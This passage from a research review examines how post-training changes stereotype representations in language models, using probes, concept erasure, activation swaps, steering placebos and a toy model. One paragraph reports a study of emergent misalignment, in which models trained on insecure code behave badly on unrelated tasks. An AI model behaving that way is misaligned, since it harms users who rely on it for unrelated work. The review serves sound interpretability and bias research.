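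The figure compares two margins in ranking accuracy, not the sizes of two signals in the network. The margins also have different baselines, since only the one for base models accounts for question difficulty. The sorting favors the post-trained model because its activations just before the answer can reflect its own upcoming decision, while the base model's activations would have to predict what another model will do.

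The ratio of the post-trained models' margin to the base models' margin also varies by cue. It is about two when the user suggests an answer. For the other cues, the base models have almost no margin, so the ratio is large and unreliable.

Post-training also appears to have changed the direction itself. In these four families, the cosine between the base and post-trained directions was only 0.04 to 0.10, so they are almost perpendicular. Taken at face value, this means very little of the later direction comes from the earlier one, and post-training may have largely created the direction rather than amplified it. But noise in the weak base signal would also lower the cosine.

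In the fifth family, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave in 5,580 times, more often than its post-trained version. Its developers say that earlier assistant models helped filter its pretraining data and wrote some of it. A "base" model may therefore already have learned some of an assistant's habits, in which case comparing it with its post-trained version will understate the effects of assistant training. This caution applies to every such comparison in the field.

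The results support the suspicion that post-training makes a model follow hints in a prompt more, and in persona studies those hints could include the words "Asian woman".

### Patterns from before tuning, and changes from other training

A difference found inside a post-trained model may have existed before post-training. For example, Qwen2-VL's female associations for workers whose gender wasn't visible fade, but they also fade in its base version, though less strongly. These associations affect the post-trained model's answers. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction at layer 16, around where the associations peaked, the share of nurses that the model called female fell from 65% to 30%, while the share for firefighters stayed at 0%. They removed the direction only in the post-trained version, so it isn't clear whether the associations already influenced answers before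 post-training.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can also change how a model represents personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) studied models that behave badly on unrelated tasks after learning to write insecure code. They ran 1,000 persona prompts through Qwen3 235B and recorded the activations at the end of each. Theirs is one of the few studies to combine persona prompts, versions from before and after training, and internal measurements. However, its "base" version is the model before this extra training, not one trained only to predict text, and its personas are mostly individual characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora.

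To estimate how many directions the personas vary in, they used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the personas vary equally in ten directions, PR is 10. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, PR is close to 1.

Training on insecure code lowered PR by 10.5% in the last layer, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only about half a point. So the differences between personas became concentrated in somewhat fewer directions, mainly just before the output. PR ignores the overall size of these differences, so a lower PR doesn't mean that the personas became more alike. On a moral questionnaire, their average answers differed more after the training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente trained one model of each kind, so a second run might give a different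 gap. Repeating the measurement on a base model and its assistant, with personas from different social groups, would show whether assistant training also reduces the number of directions in which personas vary.

### Which parts of the network change?

The clearest changes are at the position where the model answers, and they are usually largest in the later layers. This pattern is partly due to where researchers measured. The hiring study and the study of misleading cues measured only the last position, so they couldn't have found a change at the words that name a group or contain the hint. Laubrock measured both places, so the authorship results are the best evidence that the answer position changes more.

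Weights in the early layers can evidently decide a judgment that takes shape in the late layers, so a late difference in the activations doesn't mean that the late layers caused it. Laubrock also built hybrid models that combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the trained one, the hybrid judged the textbook summaries at least as well as the base model (a d′ of 0.59 against 0.43). With the first 8 layers from the trained version and the rest from the base model, d′ fell to −0.50. These figures are rough, because some hybrids did better or worse than both of the models they combined. For the negated statements, the layers that mattered were in the middle.

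Where developers released intermediate versions, most of the change came early in post-training. As a base model, OLMo 2 followed misleading cues on 5.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. After training on example responses, but before preference training, that figure was 57.7%. The decline on the textbook summaries also came at this stage in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. The example responses cover much more than safety, so these changes can't be attributed to safety tuning in particular.

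The evidence for changes at the group's own name is much weaker. It comes mainly from the words "black" and "white" in one small model, and the base version of that model may simply have failed to answer the researchers' question. Most other group labels, such as "Asian woman", have no second meaning, so even if tuning taught Llama to read "black" as a color, it may not have changed how the model represents those groups.

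## Which tests can tell suppression from change?

Suppose a base model is more likely to call an Asian woman quiet than a white woman, while its post-trained version is equally likely to call either one quiet. Suppression, erasure and reorganization could each explain this change. A toy model small enough to work out by hand shows why we can't distinguish these explanations using the models' answers, and which measurements we can use instead.

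### Three changes, one set of answers

The toy model's activations start with two numbers. The first, t, holds task content, here how strongly the scene calls for a quiet character (3 for a library, 1 for a party). The second, g, holds what the group adds, which is 1 for an Asian woman and 0 for a white woman. There is also a third number, which is 0 at first and which the output ignores. The score for the word "quiet" is a weighted sum:

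score = 1 × t + 2 × g + 0 × third number.

In the library, the Asian woman scores 3 + 2 = 5 and the white woman scores 3. Tuning could close this gap in three ways:

| Version | Activations for the Asian woman | Weights | Her score | White woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Suppression (group weight set to zero) | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
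| Erasure (group number deleted) | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Reorganization (group number moved to third place) | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 3 |

At the party, all three tuned versions give both women a 1. More scenes wouldn't help, because the score equals t in every version.

Moving the group number closes the gap only because the weight of 2 stays where it was. If the weight had moved too, the model would be as biased as before, so we can't predict fairer answers from reorganization alone.

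### What the tests would find

A probe trained on the base model labels a prompt "Asian woman" whenever the second number is above 0.5. If the prompts are split evenly between the two women, this probe is always right on the suppressed version. On the reorganized and erased versions, the second number is 0 for every prompt, so the probe is right half the time. A probe refitted to the tuned model does better on the reorganized version because it can use the third number, but it stays at chance on the erased version.

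Researchers can test the weights instead by intervening on the activations. Adding 1 to the white woman's second number leaves her score at 3 in the suppressed version but raises it to 5 in the other two, where that number still has a weight of 2. Researchers can also combine one version's activations with another's weights. With the base model's weights, the Asian woman's score is 5 again using the suppressed version's activations, but 3 using those from the other two.

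No single test separates all three changes, but the old probe and the refitted probe do so together. For a real model, the predictions are:

| Test | Suppression | Erasure | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe on the tuned model | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Refitted probe | Works | Fails | Works |
| Tuned activations copied into the base model | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap disappears |
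| Base activations copied into the tuned model | No gap | Gap returns | Gap returns |
| Push along the old direction in the tuned model | Little effect | Effect | Effect |
| Retraining on a few stereotyped examples | Gap returns fast | Gap returns slowly | Gap returns fast |

The last row comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that supposedly erased concepts come back with retraining, partly because they remain in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers the network first uses to represent each word. Fast relearning doesn't prove that a stereotype was only suppressed, since some associations are easy to learn from scratch. Researchers should compare the relearning speed with how quickly the model learns an invented stereotype it has never seen.

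Real networks complicate the table in two ways. First, if layer 20 blocks a piece of information, a probe at layer 25 will find nothing, which can be mistaken for erasure. A claim of erasure therefore has to cover every layer and position. The other complication is that a persona prompt contains the words "Asian woman", so the group itself will always be readable somewhere. The second number therefore has to stand for the expectation of quietness that comes with the label. One way to look for that expectation is to train a probe on descriptions of quiet and talkative people that mention no group, then apply it to prompts that name a group but no trait.

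The three outcomes also lack sharp boundaries. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into four and reconstruct them, then to stop outputting one of the 16, called B. They measured how often the B output ranked an input containing B above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. With the compression step fixed, suppression lowered this score to 0.505, and restoring a single number in the readout brought it back to 0.815. When the compression step could change too, a similar repair reached only 0.501, and a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511. B was still not fully erased, since a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722. But the remaining trace was too faint to be of much use, since a little added noise lowered that probe's score to 0.502.

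In those networks, training on the other 15 outputs weakened B, even when the training excluded B's own output. Ordinary assistant training might similarly weaken information about groups without including any examples about them. But B was unrelated to the other 15 numbers, so it only interfered with them. Information about race and gender helps predict many other words in real text, so training would tend to preserve it in a language model.

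### Is the probe reading the right thing?

A control task gives each word a random label to check how much a probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

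Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may just make it easier to recognize individual words.

Control tasks assume that the activations can't contain the random labels, so the probe must have learned them itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task although other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. A more serious limit for persona research is that control tasks detect only memorization. Even when selectivity is high, the activations may encode something that merely accompanies the property, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity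 to mean that they encode the property itself.

In *CogBias* (2026), probes distinguished biased from unbiased conditions with more than 99% accuracy, but they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the unbiased prompts. The remedy was to give both conditions the same structure and similar instructions, differing only in whether they encouraged the bias.

*Excess Separability* (2026) therefore pairs random labels with a second control, the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the texts. This standard is hard to meet. In a study of authorship, Laubrock found that a classifier using only word frequencies separated human from AI chat messages better than the median probe did (a d′ of 1.73 against 1.35). For personas, the equivalent would be a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. If it predicts "quiet"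 as well as the probe does, we learn little from the probe about what the network adds.

### When an old probe fails

Applying the base model's probe to the tuned model tests whether the information is still in the same place. But the probe can also fail just because tuning shifted everyone's activations by the same amount. Suppose tuning adds 3 to the toy model's second number for everyone. The white woman now has a 3 and the Asian woman a 4. Both are above 0.5, so the old probe labels both women Asian and its accuracy drops to 50%, although no information has been lost or rearranged. Laubrock avoided this by rescaling each checkpoint's activations by their own average and spread before testing the probe. It also helps to measure how well the probe ranks cases instead of how many it gets right.

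Even then, the size of the failure is hard to interpret. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a version of OLMo 3 while its developers trained it with rewards for correct code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each step fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half the decline, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing that half to reorganization and the rest to loss, since a refitted linear probe misses whatever is no longer linear. In another measurement on the same training run, a held-out probe showed no trend.

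A probe can also fail because the new texts differ from the ones it was trained on. Even within a single checkpoint, Laubrock's probes for AI-written news ranked the chat messages the wrong way around, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in two Gemma models. If a researcher trained a probe on "Asian woman" in the base model and tested it on "Ms. Huang" in the tuned one, they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the new cue or the new model.

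### Removing information to see whether it matters

Concept erasure deletes a property from the activations while the model runs. If the output then changes, the model was probably using that property. The simplest version removes the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains with another toy model why this isn't enough. Suppose the activations store the group twice, as (g, g), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe reads the second copy perfectly. The output may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the model uses, but the information is still there in both cases.

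Jiang found this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of ones. In one network, a probe scored 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 when refitted afterward. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, up to a set limit, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method Malik and ElSherief used to isolate personas. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. INLP reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine cases out of ten, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Researchers who had stopped after one direction would have concluded that the models hardly used the information.

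INLP can also remove too much. On Jiang's third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, it removed 100 directions, the most it was allowed, from activations with only 128 numbers. Deleting 100 random directions reduced those networks' performance by 31% to 64%. INLP can also leave usable information behind. In one run, a linear probe fell to chance but the network still solved the task, presumably by using the information in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

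LEACE does in one calculation what INLP does step by step. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes it as removing all linearly encoded information about a concept while distorting the rest as little as possible. That distortion may still be large if two concepts share a direction. In networks where two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions, Samanta and colleagues found that using LEACE on B more than doubled the error for A. If a model represents "quiet" and "polite" along nearly the same line, erasing one could damage the other, and the change in output wouldn't be due to the stereotype alone.

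Newer methods also try to remove nonlinear traces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) almost completely removed gender from a set of word embeddings, but gender became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions, so thorough removal also loses other information. *MANCE* (2026) therefore checks after each removal whether a newly trained neural network can still find the concept and whether other information has survived. Jiang cites earlier work in which protection against one kind of nonlinear probe failed against another, so a concept can be called erased only with respect to the probes that have been tried.

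### Swapping activations between matched models

Copying activations between a base model and its tuned version comes closest to the comparison in the toy model. It doesn't require a probe, because the answers show what the copied activations carried. Both versions must receive the same tokens, so Gupta and colleagues used the tuned model's tokenizer for both in their study of misleading cues.

The result can depend on which layer is tested. Laubrock found that copying the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred most of OLMo 2's improvement on negated statements, but the same copy transferred only 22% at layer 10, 33% at layer 16 and nothing from layer 20 on. Someone who tested only layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that tuning had not changed the representation of the statement. By that layer, later positions had already taken in information from the base model's version of the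 statement, so replacing it had no effect.

For the same reason, a successful copy shows where a difference is at one layer, but not which computation produced it. Activations at the end of the prompt include information carried over from the words "Asian woman" in earlier layers. If copying these activations restores a stereotype, the computation that produced it could still have happened at the group's name.

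A hybrid of two models can also behave unlike either of them. To check whether joining models was disruptive, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on a judgment that tuning had barely changed, whether simple factual statements are true. Those hybrids stayed within 0.08 of the range between the two original models, while on the textbook summaries one hybrid was as much as 0.46 outside it. This isn't a perfect control, because the factual judgments were far better than chance and so harder to disrupt. A persona study would need a control question on which both models are equally unsure, perhaps whether a left-handed woman is quiet.

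### How hard to push, and against what placebo

Any large enough change to the activations will alter some answers, so a steering result means little without a placebo direction for comparison. Laubrock compared the direction of interest with 100 others, half of them random directions within the activations' main range of variation and half average differences between two random halves of the same class of texts. The second kind resembles the placebo in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, but only Laubrock matched the placebo's length to that of the real direction.

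Using steps of equal length isn't always fair either. Suppose activations normally vary by 2 units along the group direction and by 0.5 along a random one. A step of 4 units is then twice the usual variation along the group direction but eight times the usual variation along the random one, so the placebo may do more damage simply because it is further outside the normal range. Matching the steps by usual variation gives the placebo a step of only 1 unit, which may be too weak to do anything. Laubrock therefore ran both. The choice mattered because, in two base models, even the direction along which the models' own answers varied beat the placebos of equal length but not those matched by usual variation.

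Removing a direction is also a poor test when the activations vary too little along it. In one of Jiang's pretrained networks, they varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. That small drop does not show whether the network used the information, and erasing the whole set of directions eliminated most of its performance on the task. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) controls for this problem by comparing LEACE with a random erasure that removes the same amount of variation.

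To keep interventions realistic, Laubrock mostly used steps of two standard deviations and recorded how many of the shifted activations stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of activations from ordinary texts. Adding 40 times the effect of a name would need strong justification by that standard.

Getting a model to produce the right word more often doesn't necessarily mean that it has recovered. Samanta and colleagues tried a second repair that made the silent B output much larger. But the output also responded more strongly to inputs without B, and its ranking score was 0.159, far worse than guessing. If steering makes a tuned model write "quiet" more often, researchers should check that the increase is larger for Asian women than for everyone else.

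### Why a jump in probe accuracy doesn't date a representation

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, which makes it possible to see when something changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha used four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Their prompts assigned a one-word task to each of several names, added unrelated words, and then asked for the task of one name:

| Checkpoint | Wrong answers out of 400 |
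|---|---|
| Base model | 194 |
| After training on example responses | 58 |
| After training on preferences | 49 |
| Final model | 48 |

Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the first of these steps and then leveled off. Ravulapalli and Chadha say this comparison doesn't establish that training on example responses taught the model to keep track of who has which task, even though the rise suggests it. The toy model shows why the comparison isn't enough.

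Suppose some noise blurs the second number, and the two groups' averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. The best possible probe is then right 79% of the time. If tuning doubles the distance to 3.2, the probe is right 95% of the time. That matches the size of the jump, even though the representation already existed and only became stronger. These figures are only an illustration, because the real task had more than two options. Tuning could also have moved information from an earlier position to the last one, where the probe was, or turned a nonlinear trace into a linear one. A rise in accuracy therefore shows when information became easier to read, and a fall shows only that it became harder to read.

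The study also shows that information can reach a model's output without changing its choice, which corrects the common inference that information found by a probe but not reflected in the choice was blocked before the output. For example, a model might choose between "outgoing", which always scores 0, and "quiet", which scores −1 for an Asian woman and −2 for a white woman. It would always choose "outgoing", even if a probe of its activations could tell the women apart perfectly. The scores for "quiet" distinguish them just as well, so the information reached the output but was too weak to change the choice.

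Ravulapalli and Chadha described this example abstractly and then tested for it. They trained one decoder on the final activations of Pythia 1.4B, a small base model, and another on its scores for the possible answers. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, neither decoder was detectably better. With only 20 training examples per answer, this is weak evidence that the two are equal, but it shows that a gap between a probe's result and the model's answer needn't mean that information was lost between the activations and the scores.

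Comparing steering results across checkpoints can lead to a similar mistake. When a probe chose the direction, steering repaired 56 of 298 errors early in Pythia's training and 174 of 271 at the end. Much of this gain may have come from a better probe rather than a more responsive model, because steering toward the known right answer had already repaired 239 of the early errors.

Comparing the directions at different training stages helps somewhat. Gupta and colleagues measured OLMo 2's directions for following misleading cues, first after training on example responses and again in the final model. The two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, so the later stages mostly kept the directions the first stage had produced. But each stage changes many things at once, and researchers can't tell from released checkpoints which part of the training data was responsible.

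To tell suppression from change, researchers have to train models themselves. Laubrock trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and added nearly 2,000 judgments of news texts to some of them. With correct labels, the model's d′ for telling AI-written from human-written news was 4.28 on new texts. It was 0.13 with random labels, 0.04 with judgments about the texts' topic, and −0.30 with no added judgments. Probe results at the text itself hardly changed, so a small amount of training data changed the readout. The correct labels also made the model worse than chance on chat messages (−0.58), because the differences between AI-written and human chats are not the same as those in news. Safety examples about one group or one kind of text might similarly make a model worse on others.

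### Comparing features instead of directions

All these methods require researchers to choose a property in advance, but a crosscoder can find changes that nobody thought to look for. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from two models at once, which shows which features they share and which belong to only one. A stereotype feature found only in the base model would suggest erasure, while a shared one would suggest suppression.

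The main danger is that a crosscoder, which favors using few features, may leave out a feature for the base model, where it is weak, but include it for the tuned model, where it is stronger. A strengthened feature would then look new. Separately trained autoencoders can also disagree about the same network. Tumurchuluun and colleagues used two sets for Llama. With one set, removing features whose effects carried over between languages changed the measured bias more, on average, than removing other features did, but the other set showed no such pattern. A crosscoder is therefore better for suggesting what to test than for deciding between suppression and change. Laubrock cites earlier crosscoder work suggesting that much of what chat training adds appears at the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. If only the tuned model's prompts contain those markers, some of the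 difference between the models will come from the prompt format.

### A design for persona prompts

A study of the stereotype of the quiet Asian woman could combine these methods. It would start with unfinished interviews, which base models can continue. The prompts would signal each group by a label, a surname, or a remark by the respondent about her background. Results can depend on the cue, and the title of *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) suggests that probes can too. The study should therefore train and report a separate probe for each cue, and leave out surnames that the models don't connect with the group. "Left-handed" would serve as a control label. Some interviews would also include behavior that shows the respondent is quiet or talkative, to check that a fair model still responds to that evidence.

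Researchers would give the base model and every released post-training checkpoint the same text, token for token, and would add chat markers only in a separate condition. They would also train three copies of one base model on the same general conversations. The first copy would also be trained on the safety examples that mention ethnicity, the second on an equal number of safety examples about other subjects, and the third on no safety examples. Without these copies, researchers could attribute a change to post-training but not specifically to safety tuning.

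On each run, the researchers would record the scores for "quiet" and several other adjectives, the written reply, any refusal, and the activations at the group's name, later words and the answer. Personas can shift a probe's readings, so its training examples should include several characters, some of whom contradict the stereotype. The researchers would intervene in both directions at many layers, keeping the activations within their ordinary range. Placebo interventions would include random directions and the difference in activations between left-handed and right-handed people.

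Researchers would be wise to try the tests first on copies of the base model that they have altered in known ways. They can produce suppression by training only the last few layers to treat the groups alike, erasure by running INLP or LEACE at every layer, and reorganization by moving the trait's direction at one layer without adjusting the layers above. If the tests can't identify these cases, their results on a released assistant are weak evidence. Erasure may be the difficult case, because the unlearning methods examined in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) mostly made the output insensitive to information that remained readable inside the model.

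The researchers would publish in advance what would count against each explanation, with thresholds such as these:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Tuning removed an existing bias | The base model's gap is no larger than the gap between two lists of white surnames |
| Suppression | Tuned activations, copied into the base model, leave less than a quarter of its gap at every layer |
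| Erasure | Any probe, linear or not, finds the association above its controls at any layer, or the gap returns much faster than an invented stereotype can be taught |
| Reorganization | The old probe does as well as the refitted one throughout the network, or neither beats its controls |
| Closer attention to the prompt, with no change specific to the group | The gap between groups changes much more than the gap between left-handed and right-handed people |
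| Safety tuning as the cause | The copies trained without examples about ethnicity change just as much |

Some results would probably be mixed, with suppression at one layer and reorganization at another, so the study should report them by layer and cue instead of drawing one conclusion about the whole model.

The number of models matters more than the number of prompts. Laubrock scored hundreds of texts but based the main test on six averages, one per model family, because results from the same family aren't independent. If tuning had no consistent effect, three families would all change in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight, and six families would do so one time in 64.
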